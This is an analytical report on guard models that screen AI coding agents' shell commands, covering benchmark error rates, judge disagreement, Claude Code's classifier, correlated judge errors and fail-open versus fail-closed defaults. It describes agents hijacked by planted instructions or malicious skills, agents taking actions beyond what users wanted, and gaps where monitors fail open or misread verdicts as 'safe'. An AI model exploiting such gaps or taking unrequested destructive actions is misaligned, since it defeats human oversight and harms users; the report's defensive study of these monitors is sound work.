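To see how CARE compares with simpler guards, its authors ran several of them on 549 shell commands, of which 220 were labelled dangerous and 329 safe. Three of these guards use the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, at temperature zero, and differ in what they ask it:

- The first prompt addresses the model as a coding agent about to run the command, tells it to follow "standard safety guidelines", and asks for "safe" or "dangerous".
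- The second addresses it as a security analyst and defines "dangerous" by seven threats, including destruction, escape from the workspace, exposure of credentials and abuse of resources.
- The third comes from NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. It assigns no role, lists five kinds of bad behaviour, and asks whether the command is unsafe, yes or no.

The authors also ran three guard models with their developers' own prompts. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

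| Guard | Misses (of 220) | False blocks (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, bare question | 81 (36.8%) | 56 (17.0%) |
| Qwen, seven threats | 72 (32.7%) | 37 (11.2%) |
| Qwen, NeMo's question | 92 (41.8%) | 25 (7.6%) |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 39 (17.7%) | 151 (45.9%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 133 (60.5%) | 4 (1.2%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 154 (70.0%) | 6 (1.8%) |
| CARE | 53 (24.1%) | 3 (0.9%) |

Listing the seven threats led to fewer misses and fewer false blocks than the bare question, which a change in strictness alone could not do. NeMo's question made the model more lenient than the list did, with 20 more misses and 12 fewer false blocks. The error totals also show that the bare question and the list must have produced different verdicts on at least 28 commands (5%), and the bare question and NeMo's on at least 42 (8%).

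The prompts assign different roles, ask for different answers and, above all, define "dangerous" differently, so these differences in results do not measure sensitivity to wording the way an excess flip rate does. The second prompt's seven threats are the seven families into which *CARE* sorts its dangerous commands, so that prompt gives the model the benchmark's own definition. NeMo's list omits two of these families, escape from the workspace and downloading code to run it. This omission may explain much of the increase in misses, because the two families account for 85 of the 220 dangerous commands.

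With the seven threats in its prompt, Qwen recognised 22 of 26 destructive commands and 23 of 24 that install something persistent, but only 40 of 80 that escape the workspace. Those 40 misses are more than half of its total. Apart from the threats, the prompt contained only the command, so Qwen had to judge whether a command left the workspace without being given the workspace's location. CARE, which has the location, found 50 of the 80, so the missing information cannot be the only difficulty. The labels that sort commands into these families are approximate, as the authors acknowledge.

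Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed most of the dangerous commands and blocked almost no safe ones, as one would expect of guards designed for written text. The test was hardly fair to gpt-oss-safeguard, because it apparently received no policy about commands. Granite Guardian made the opposite error and blocked nearly half of the safe commands.

Guards with similar accuracy can again disagree widely. The static version of CARE was right on 89% of the commands, and Qwen with the seven threats was right on 80%. Only CARE was right on 70 commands and only Qwen on 20, so they disagreed on 90 of 549 (16%). CARE and Llama Guard 3 disagreed on 104 (19%).

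### Labels and the mix of commands

None of the 549 labels is based on the situation in which the command would be run. The dangerous commands come mainly from collections of simulated attacks, and the safe ones from a collection of ordinary shell commands paired with descriptions of what they do. Deleting the system's logs counts as dangerous, even though an engineer might do it routinely on a disposable test machine. The benchmark has no way to give a guard model credit for requesting this context before classifying a command.

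False blocks depend heavily on which safe commands the researchers choose. *CARE* includes a second pool of 547 safe commands, 170 of which do something that looks dangerous, such as deleting old temporary files. On three samples from this pool, CARE's false blocks rose from 0.9% to between 8% and 13%. Qwen's false blocks with the seven threats rose from 11% to between 22% and 25%. Llama Guard 3 stayed lowest, at 4% to 7%. An agent that often deletes or moves files would run into many more false blocks than the main results suggest.

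Dangerous commands make up 40% of the main test, but probably far less of an agent's real work. If 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, Qwen with the seven threats would catch about 67 of them and block about 1,110 safe ones. CARE would catch about 76 and block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

A small change in CARE's warning threshold has a large effect. In the static version, which blocks every command that draws a warning, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 cuts misses from 53 to 7 but raises false blocks from 6 to 76. The reason is probably how CARE scores commands whose type it does not recognise. Each gets a type score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to its total, so at a threshold of 0.10 they all draw warnings. At 0.15, they draw warnings only if something else about them is suspicious. Choosing the threshold therefore means making a policy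 decision about whether to treat commands of unknown type as dangerous.

False blocks also accumulate while an agent works. In one test, an agent attempted 300 legitimate tasks with up to five turns each. Qwen with the bare question issued 217 denials, and the share of tasks solved fell from 65% without a guard to 57%. With CARE, which issued four denials, the share stayed at 65%.

Denying a command may also lead the agent to do something it would not otherwise have done, and no fixed list of commands can capture that effect. Ray ran an agent on 389 pairs of identical tasks containing planted hostile instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter judge checking its actions in only one run of each pair. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 29 pairs and only with it in 22. Ray takes the 22 as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour, but some of them could be due to chance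 unless the agent's runs were fully repeatable.

Ray also scored 23 judges, including Llama Guard 3, on short instructions without context. Of the 132 instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were an attacker's goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal above a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping misses low therefore meant blocking many ordinary requests. With a threshold chosen to keep misses at or below 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the attacker's goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. A larger set of violations would have allowed a less cautious threshold, so the 78% is partly due to the small sample.

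### Three judges of the same agent runs

A judge that reviews a finished run has much more information than a guard that must decide beforehand. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to assess agents that had installed risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code from public marketplaces. Of the 263 skills, 139 were plainly malicious. The other 124 were risky only in context, since their actions would be acceptable if the user had explicitly permitted them.

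Averaged over 15 combinations of model and agent software, the agents took a dangerous action in 22.0% of tasks with plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of tasks with context-dependent ones. For skills that collect private data, the rates were 12.8% and 54.8%. The agents could usually recognise an obvious theft of data, but often failed to question the same collection when it looked like part of the task.

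For each task, the judge received the agent's output, the logs, and a policy listing what the agent was allowed and forbidden to do. This policy defined "dangerous" far more exactly than a general rule against dangerous commands could. To check how much the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had three models assess the context-dependent runs of four agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the benchmark's standard judge, on 89.0% of the "dangerous" verdicts on average, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with it on 78.5%. Combined with the share of runs each judge considered dangerous, these figures imply kappas of roughly 0.75 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't report how often Claude and Gemini agreed with each other, but they must have agreed on between about 67% and 90% of the runs.

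The choice of judge changed the results for individual agents.

| Share of runs judged dangerous by | GPT-5.4 agent | Opus 4.6 agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | GLM 5.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (standard judge) | 37.1% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.9% | 25.8% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 21.8% | 33.1% | 21.8% |

For every agent, Claude judged fewer runs dangerous than the standard judge did. The researchers read the disagreements and found that Claude often treated an action as harmless because it had failed or had only reached a stand-in for a real service. Under the prompt's rules, however, attempting an action that the task's policy forbade was enough to make a run dangerous. In a sandbox, where stand-ins replace all outside services, a judge that equates danger with actual damage would find very little danger.

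"Dangerous" can reasonably mean either that an action did harm or that it could have. An agent that tries to delete the wrong folder and fails because the folder is write-protected has done no damage, but its user would want to know about the attempt. Here the policy specified which meaning to use, so Claude failed to apply the definition when it gave its verdicts.

Gemini disagreed for the simpler reason that it often didn't look at the evidence. In 64.5% of its completed assessments, it opened none of the evidence files and judged from the instructions and the task description. When it did open files, its agreement with the standard judge rose substantially. Low agreement between two guards can therefore mean that one of them never examined the action.

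These explanations depend on the researchers' reading of the cases. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was the most reliable of the three judges, but they don't report how often it agreed with independent human labels. The 89.0% and 78.5% measure closeness to that model, which may have made errors.

### Anthropic's command classifier

The figures for Claude Code's two-stage classifier come from its developer, Anthropic. They cover the two samples of real use described earlier and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

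| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the first row, the second stage releases about 810 of the 850 calls that the first flagged. It also increases misses in both of the other rows, and for the synthetic leaks they roughly triple, from 18 to 57. The 17% is much less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% may be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, but Anthropic does not explain it.

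In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of the history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

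A version of the classifier that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are the main reason for the misses, but without them the classifier can't avoid a large class of false blocks. If a user writes "get the build working again" and the agent tries to run `rm -rf build/`, the classifier has to decide whether fixing a build includes deleting its output.

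In August 2026, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and both let the other 110 through. Testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

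The comparison is with people who click through a long series of requests, as many programmers do when they use such tools. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. The comparison does not measure how well people recognise danger when they concentrate, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. It also counts only missed dangerous commands, so a guard that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, we can infer little from the result about cases such as the build folder, where the verdict depends on the circumstances.

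Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work.

Two outside organisations have tested the classifier by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including the state of the repository and whether it was public, and misses fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a part of the test set that Anthropic had not seen. This supports the view that missing context causes some of the errors, but Anthropic also added rules about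 handling data, and it gives no matching figure for false blocks.

The other organisation, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hostile instructions, and none succeeded with the classifier switched on. But even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded, or about two in 2,160. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so there were almost none left for the classifier to catch.

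## What happens when guards disagree or give no verdict: fail-open and fail-closed defaults

When two guard models return opposite verdicts on a command, a combining rule determines whether the system runs it, for example "block if either guard flags the command". When a guard returns no usable verdict because it timed out, its server was down or its answer was malformed, the system falls back on a default. A fail-open default lets the command run, and a fail-closed default stops it.

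### Combining two verdicts

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous. Guard A misses 10% of the dangerous commands and falsely blocks 5% of the safe ones. Guard B misses 20% and falsely blocks 2%. If their errors are independent, both guards miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the dangerous commands, or one command. At least one guard falsely blocks 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% of the safe commands, or about 66.

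| Rule | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A alone | 5 | 47.5 |
| Guard B alone | 10 | 19 |
| Block if either guard flags the command | 1 | 65.6 |
| Block only if both guards flag it | 14 | 1 |

The guards conflict on about 78 commands, 13 of which are dangerous. The two combining rules give different results only on these 78.

The better rule depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false block. If a miss is more than about 5.2 times as harmful, blocking when either guard flags causes the least total harm. If it is less than 4.5 times as harmful, blocking only when both guards flag is best. Between those values, guard B alone does slightly better than either rule. Guard A alone is never the best choice at any ratio.

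Claude Code uses both rules. Its classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it. According to Anthropic's figures, this removes far more false blocks than correct ones. However, an objection from either the classifier or any other check is enough. A fixed deny rule blocks an action by itself, and according to Anthropic's configuration reference, an "ask" rule still prompts the user.

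### Errors that guards share

Guards often make the same mistakes, which changes this calculation. In the extreme case, all five of A's misses are among B's ten, and all of B's false blocks are among A's. Paying for a second guard then brings no benefit, because blocking on either flag gives the same result as A alone, and requiring both flags gives the same result as B alone.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Complete overlap |
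|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag: misses | 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Either flag: false blocks | 65.6 | 54.2 | 47.5 |
| Both flags: misses | 14 | 11.7 | 10 |
| Both flags: false blocks | 1 | 12.3 | 19 |

Combining two guards helps less when they tend to make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, blocking when either guard flags a command misses three times as many dangerous commands as it would if the errors were independent, and blocking only when both flag it produces about twelve times as many false blocks.

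The 0.39 comes from a study of nine LLM judges from seven model families, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. From the average correlation *r* between the errors of *k* judges, Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

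effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, Kohli identified the best judge from the same labels, and the best judge varied across collections. A developer who has to choose a judge in advance may therefore do better with the panel.

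Kohli also sampled items evenly from three levels of human disagreement, so on many items a large minority of people had given the answer counted as wrong. In those cases, the judges may have shared a defensible reading rather than a mistake.

Other studies found comparable losses in different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of replies provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Counting every vote as a separate observation also exaggerated the evidence, making a difference between replies statistically significant in 79% of resampled panels, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

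*SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for e-commerce data with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. It estimated that the panel amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, adding prompts within one family could yield at most 1.9 effective votes, while adding families could yield up to 2.9.

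Running one judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took a majority vote over several runs of the same judge. The errors of Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between runs, so five runs were worth barely more than one independent vote. For MiniMax judges the correlation was about 0.7, and five runs were worth 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes. Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

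In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 items that another judge got wrong with high confidence. These items are probably unusually misleading, and some may be mislabeled, so juries may correct a larger share of errors made with less confidence.

None of these studies tested safety verdicts, but the results in *CARE* allow a similar calculation. Although CARE's static version follows fixed rules and Qwen is a language model, the static version and Qwen with the seven-threat prompt were both wrong on 39 of the 549 commands. If their errors had been independent among the dangerous commands and among the safe ones, both would have been wrong on about 18.

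CARE's static version falsely blocked only six safe commands, so at least 33 of the 39 shared errors were misses. Blocking a command when either guard flagged it would have missed 33 to 39 of the 220 dangerous commands. That is fewer than the 53 that CARE's static version missed alone, but about twice the 17 expected if the guards' errors were independent. False blocks would have risen from 6 to around 40.

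CARE's full version works more like a rule that requires two flags, because its LLM judge can release commands that have drawn a warning. In the main test, the judge reviewed 23 commands and released three, all of them safe. CARE's developers then tested 600 commands that a language model had written when asked to carry out attacks. With the judge on, the share of commands that passed the guard and ran successfully in a sandbox rose from 37.3% to 52.5%, or by 91 commands. The same model wrote and judged the commands, which the developers suggest may explain the wrong releases. A second guard that uses the same model as the agent may therefore be a poor choice for deciding what to release.

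A system can also handle shared errors by gathering different evidence instead of more votes. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges is likely to have accepted the same false claim and sends those cases to be checked against evidence. For `rm -rf build/`, the equivalent check would be listing the folder's contents.

### One guard without a verdict

Now suppose guard A works alone and returns no verdict on a random 2% of the commands. These 20 commands include an average of 1 dangerous command and 19 safe ones. On the other 980, guard A makes its usual errors, averaging 4.9 misses and 46.6 false blocks. A fail-open default allows the 20 commands, and a fail-closed default blocks them. A third option is to send them to guard B.

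The next table also shows a less favourable case in which the guard still fails on 20 commands, but 10 of them are dangerous.

| When guard A gives no verdict | Random failures: misses | Random failures: false blocks | Clustered failures: misses | Clustered failures: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (fail-open) | 5.9 | 46.6 | 14 | 47 |
| Block (fail-closed) | 4.9 | 65.6 | 4 | 57 |
| Use guard B's verdict | 5.1 | 46.9 | 6 | 47.2 |

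If guard failures are random and 5% of commands are dangerous, failing closed blocks 19 safe commands for every dangerous one it stops. It is therefore the better default only if a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false block. This threshold equals the ratio of safe to dangerous commands because, without a verdict, the decision can be based only on how common dangerous commands are. If 1% of commands were dangerous, the threshold would be 99.

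With clustered failures, fail-closed prevents ten misses but causes ten false blocks, so it is better whenever a miss is worse than a false block. Clustering is plausible because a long or unusual command may be more likely both to be dangerous and to exceed a time limit, and because a language model may refuse to discuss harmful text instead of labelling it. A developer can check for clustering by having people label a sample of the items on which the guard failed, but cannot detect it from the overall failure rate, which is 2% in both cases here.

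Guard B is a good backup in both cases because it keeps misses close to the fail-closed figure and false blocks close to the fail-open figure. The calculation assumes that B still works when A fails, which is unlikely if both run on the same provider's servers and those servers go down.

Failures can also cluster in time. If a guard is unavailable for 2% of a month, that could be a single outage of about 14 hours. During that outage, a fail-closed default would stop every agent that depends on the guard, and a fail-open default would let every command run unchecked.

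Retrying a request helps only with some failures. If each attempt fails independently 2% of the time, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.04%. If something in the command causes the failure, the retry will probably fail too.

### Malformed answers and misread verdicts

A malformed answer is harder to detect than an outage because the guard still returns something. However the software that reads the answer handles text that doesn't match the expected format, that behavior is a default, even if the developer never thought of it as one.

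The way malformed answers are counted can change a published result considerably. Weng and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's answers under the original policy and an equivalent rewording 735 times. In 153 of these comparisons (21%), the answer to the reworded policy was malformed. Excluding those 153 gave an excess flip rate of 7.6%, while counting them all as flips gave 26.6%. The judges had to answer in JSON, a structured text format, but the researchers did not use the providers' tools for enforcing it, because not all providers support them equally. Those tools would probably have prevented many of the malformed answers.

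A deployed system would probably fall between the two rates. With a fixed default, a malformed answer changes the outcome only if the default differs from the original verdict. If the default differed from the original verdict for half the malformed answers, the excess rate would be about 16%.

Different defaults can also distort a comparison between guards. In *CARE*, the LLM judge that reviews borderline commands must answer in one word. If the system cannot read the answer, it denies the command. Two of the guards compared with CARE, Qwen with the bare question and Qwen with the seven threats, allow the command in that case. Their 81 and 72 misses include any dangerous commands allowed this way, even though the model never judged them safe.

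The rule for reading a guard's answer can also cause errors. The third Qwen guard, which uses NeMo's question, has to answer "yes" for unsafe or "no" for safe. As printed in *CARE*, the rule allows a command if the letters "no" appear anywhere in the answer, so "I cannot tell" would count as "safe". The paper also describes the rule as an exact match, so the actual software may be stricter.

CARE's fail-closed rule covers only some parsing failures. CARE parses each command into its parts before involving any language model. If parsing fails, it denies the command only if the command contains a term from a high-risk list. In a test of 65 dangerous commands written for bash, a common command interpreter, parsing failed on seven (11%). The paper describes these as denials, but it also reports that CARE detected only 89% of the 65. When the developers adapted the commands for another interpreter,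 CARE detected all of them, and seven decisions changed. These figures fit together better if CARE had originally allowed the seven commands.

A default can make an experiment impossible to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two replies was better. When a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose 32 percentage points from the first round to the final decision. But when the software could not read a first-round answer, it recorded a vote for reply A, and it did not log how often this happened. If the weak judge often gave unreadable answers, some of the apparent improvement came from replacing these automatic votes with real ones. The researchers therefore decline to attribute the gain to the debate.

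Software sometimes records a verdict that the guard didn't give. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, compared the probabilities that each of two guards assigned to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next token. One of the guards writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the probabilities at the first position, both labels had almost no probability, but "safe" was always slightly higher. The comparison therefore returned "safe" every time, even though the guard actually blocked almost everything.

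When a format failure is misread as "safe", no error message appears, so neither the fail-open nor the fail-closed default applies. The researchers now add the probabilities of the two labels and treat a total well below 1 as a format failure. A developer can use the same check in a live system, so that a false "safe" is treated as a missing verdict and the default applies. Testing the guard on a few items with obvious answers before each release would also reveal the problem.

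### Defaults in Claude Code

Claude Code fails closed for its own classifier and usually fails open for checks that users add. In auto mode, Anthropic's server can review an action as part of the agent's normal request to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, Claude Code denies the action if the server returns no verdict, because the response ends before the review arrives or the review is unreadable. On a direct connection to Anthropic, it also denies the action if the check times out.

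If the server does not review the session at all, for example because a company's proxy removes the request for a review, Claude Code instead sends its own requests to a classifier. This is the backup-guard option from the table. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session begins in manual mode, and the user approves most commands. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, so these distinctions affect many users.

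Claude Code users can add checks called hooks, which can be scripts, web services or other tools that run before an action and can deny it. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, if a hook relies on an external tool and that tool reports an error or its server is not connected, "execution continues". In an older version of the documentation, a script that ends with exit code 2 blocks the action, while any other error code lets it continue. Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting that makes a failed script or web-service hook block the action instead.

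The reference illustrates hooks with a script that denies any command containing `rm -rf`, and applies it to a command that deletes the folder `/tmp/build`. If the script crashed with an ordinary error code, it would neither deny nor approve the deletion. The command would continue to the normal permission checks, so in auto mode the classifier could still block it. A guard that fails open is therefore abstaining if other checks follow it, and the action goes ahead unchecked only when the last guard fails open.

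Someone who writes a hook may not expect this behaviour, because a working hook and one that always crashes look the same until someone proposes a command that the hook should deny. Anthropic recommends using permission rules for firm prohibitions, partly because the filter that decides when a hook runs is not fully reliable. When Claude Code cannot determine which commands a line contains, it runs the hook anyway, which is the cautious choice.

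### The case for each default

The usual argument for fail-closed comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" as a design principle, crediting the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argued that a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which users notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that permits everything except listed cases tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

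The guard that appeared to block nothing made the second kind of mistake. If the same misreading had produced "unsafe" every time, the first harmless prompt would have exposed it. A guard that applies the rule "block any dangerous command" also departs from the principle when it works normally, because it permits whatever it does not recognise as dangerous. A fail-closed default blocks commands that receive no verdict, but the guard still permits dangerous commands it does not recognise.

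A fail-closed default adds false blocks even when failures are rare. In the example with random failures, it raised them from 46.6 to 65.6 per 1,000 commands, about the same number as adding guard B and blocking on either flag. But adding B reduced misses from five to one, while the fail-closed default left them at 4.9. Money spent on making a guard fail less often, or on a backup, may therefore prevent more harm than failing closed. Users may also switch off a guard that blocks too often.

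Failing open makes the most sense when danger is rare, mistakes are reversible and interruptions are disruptive. A tool that helps someone search their own files probably does more harm by stopping for an hour than by running unchecked for that time. The main risk of failing open is that nobody notices the guard is down. The system therefore needs to record every unchecked action and alert someone when the number rises, and the records are useful only if the actions can still be reversed.

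A system can use different defaults for different actions. Suppose 20% of an agent's deletions are dangerous but only 0.1% of its file reads are. If guard failures are random, blocking an unchecked deletion is the better choice when allowing a dangerous one is more than four times as harmful as blocking a safe one. For file reads, it would have to be more than 999 times as harmful. The same system could therefore reasonably fail closed for deletions and fail open for reads.

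### Asking a person

A system can also leave conflicts and missing verdicts to a person. In the example with independent errors, guards A and B conflict on about 78 of the 1,000 commands, including 13 dangerous ones. If a person judged all 78 correctly, only about one miss and one false block would remain, which is better than either combining rule on both counts. If the person also decided the commands on which guard A alone gave no verdict, those would account for 20 questions per 1,000 commands.

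The benefit of asking a person depends almost entirely on how carefully they read. The testers in Anthropic's August 2026 comparison blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, a person would stop about two of the 13 dangerous commands on which the guards disagree, leaving about 12 misses in total. Blocking only when both guards flag a command gives 14 misses and interrupts no one. People may pay more attention to 78 questions than to 1,000, especially if the prompt explains why the guards disagree, but the testers' results don't cover that.

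Asking a person also requires someone to be there to answer. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script without choosing a permission mode, recent versions start in manual mode and deny any action that needs approval, unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it. A system that asks a person still needs a default for when nobody answers, and an agent that runs overnight will use that default for every question.
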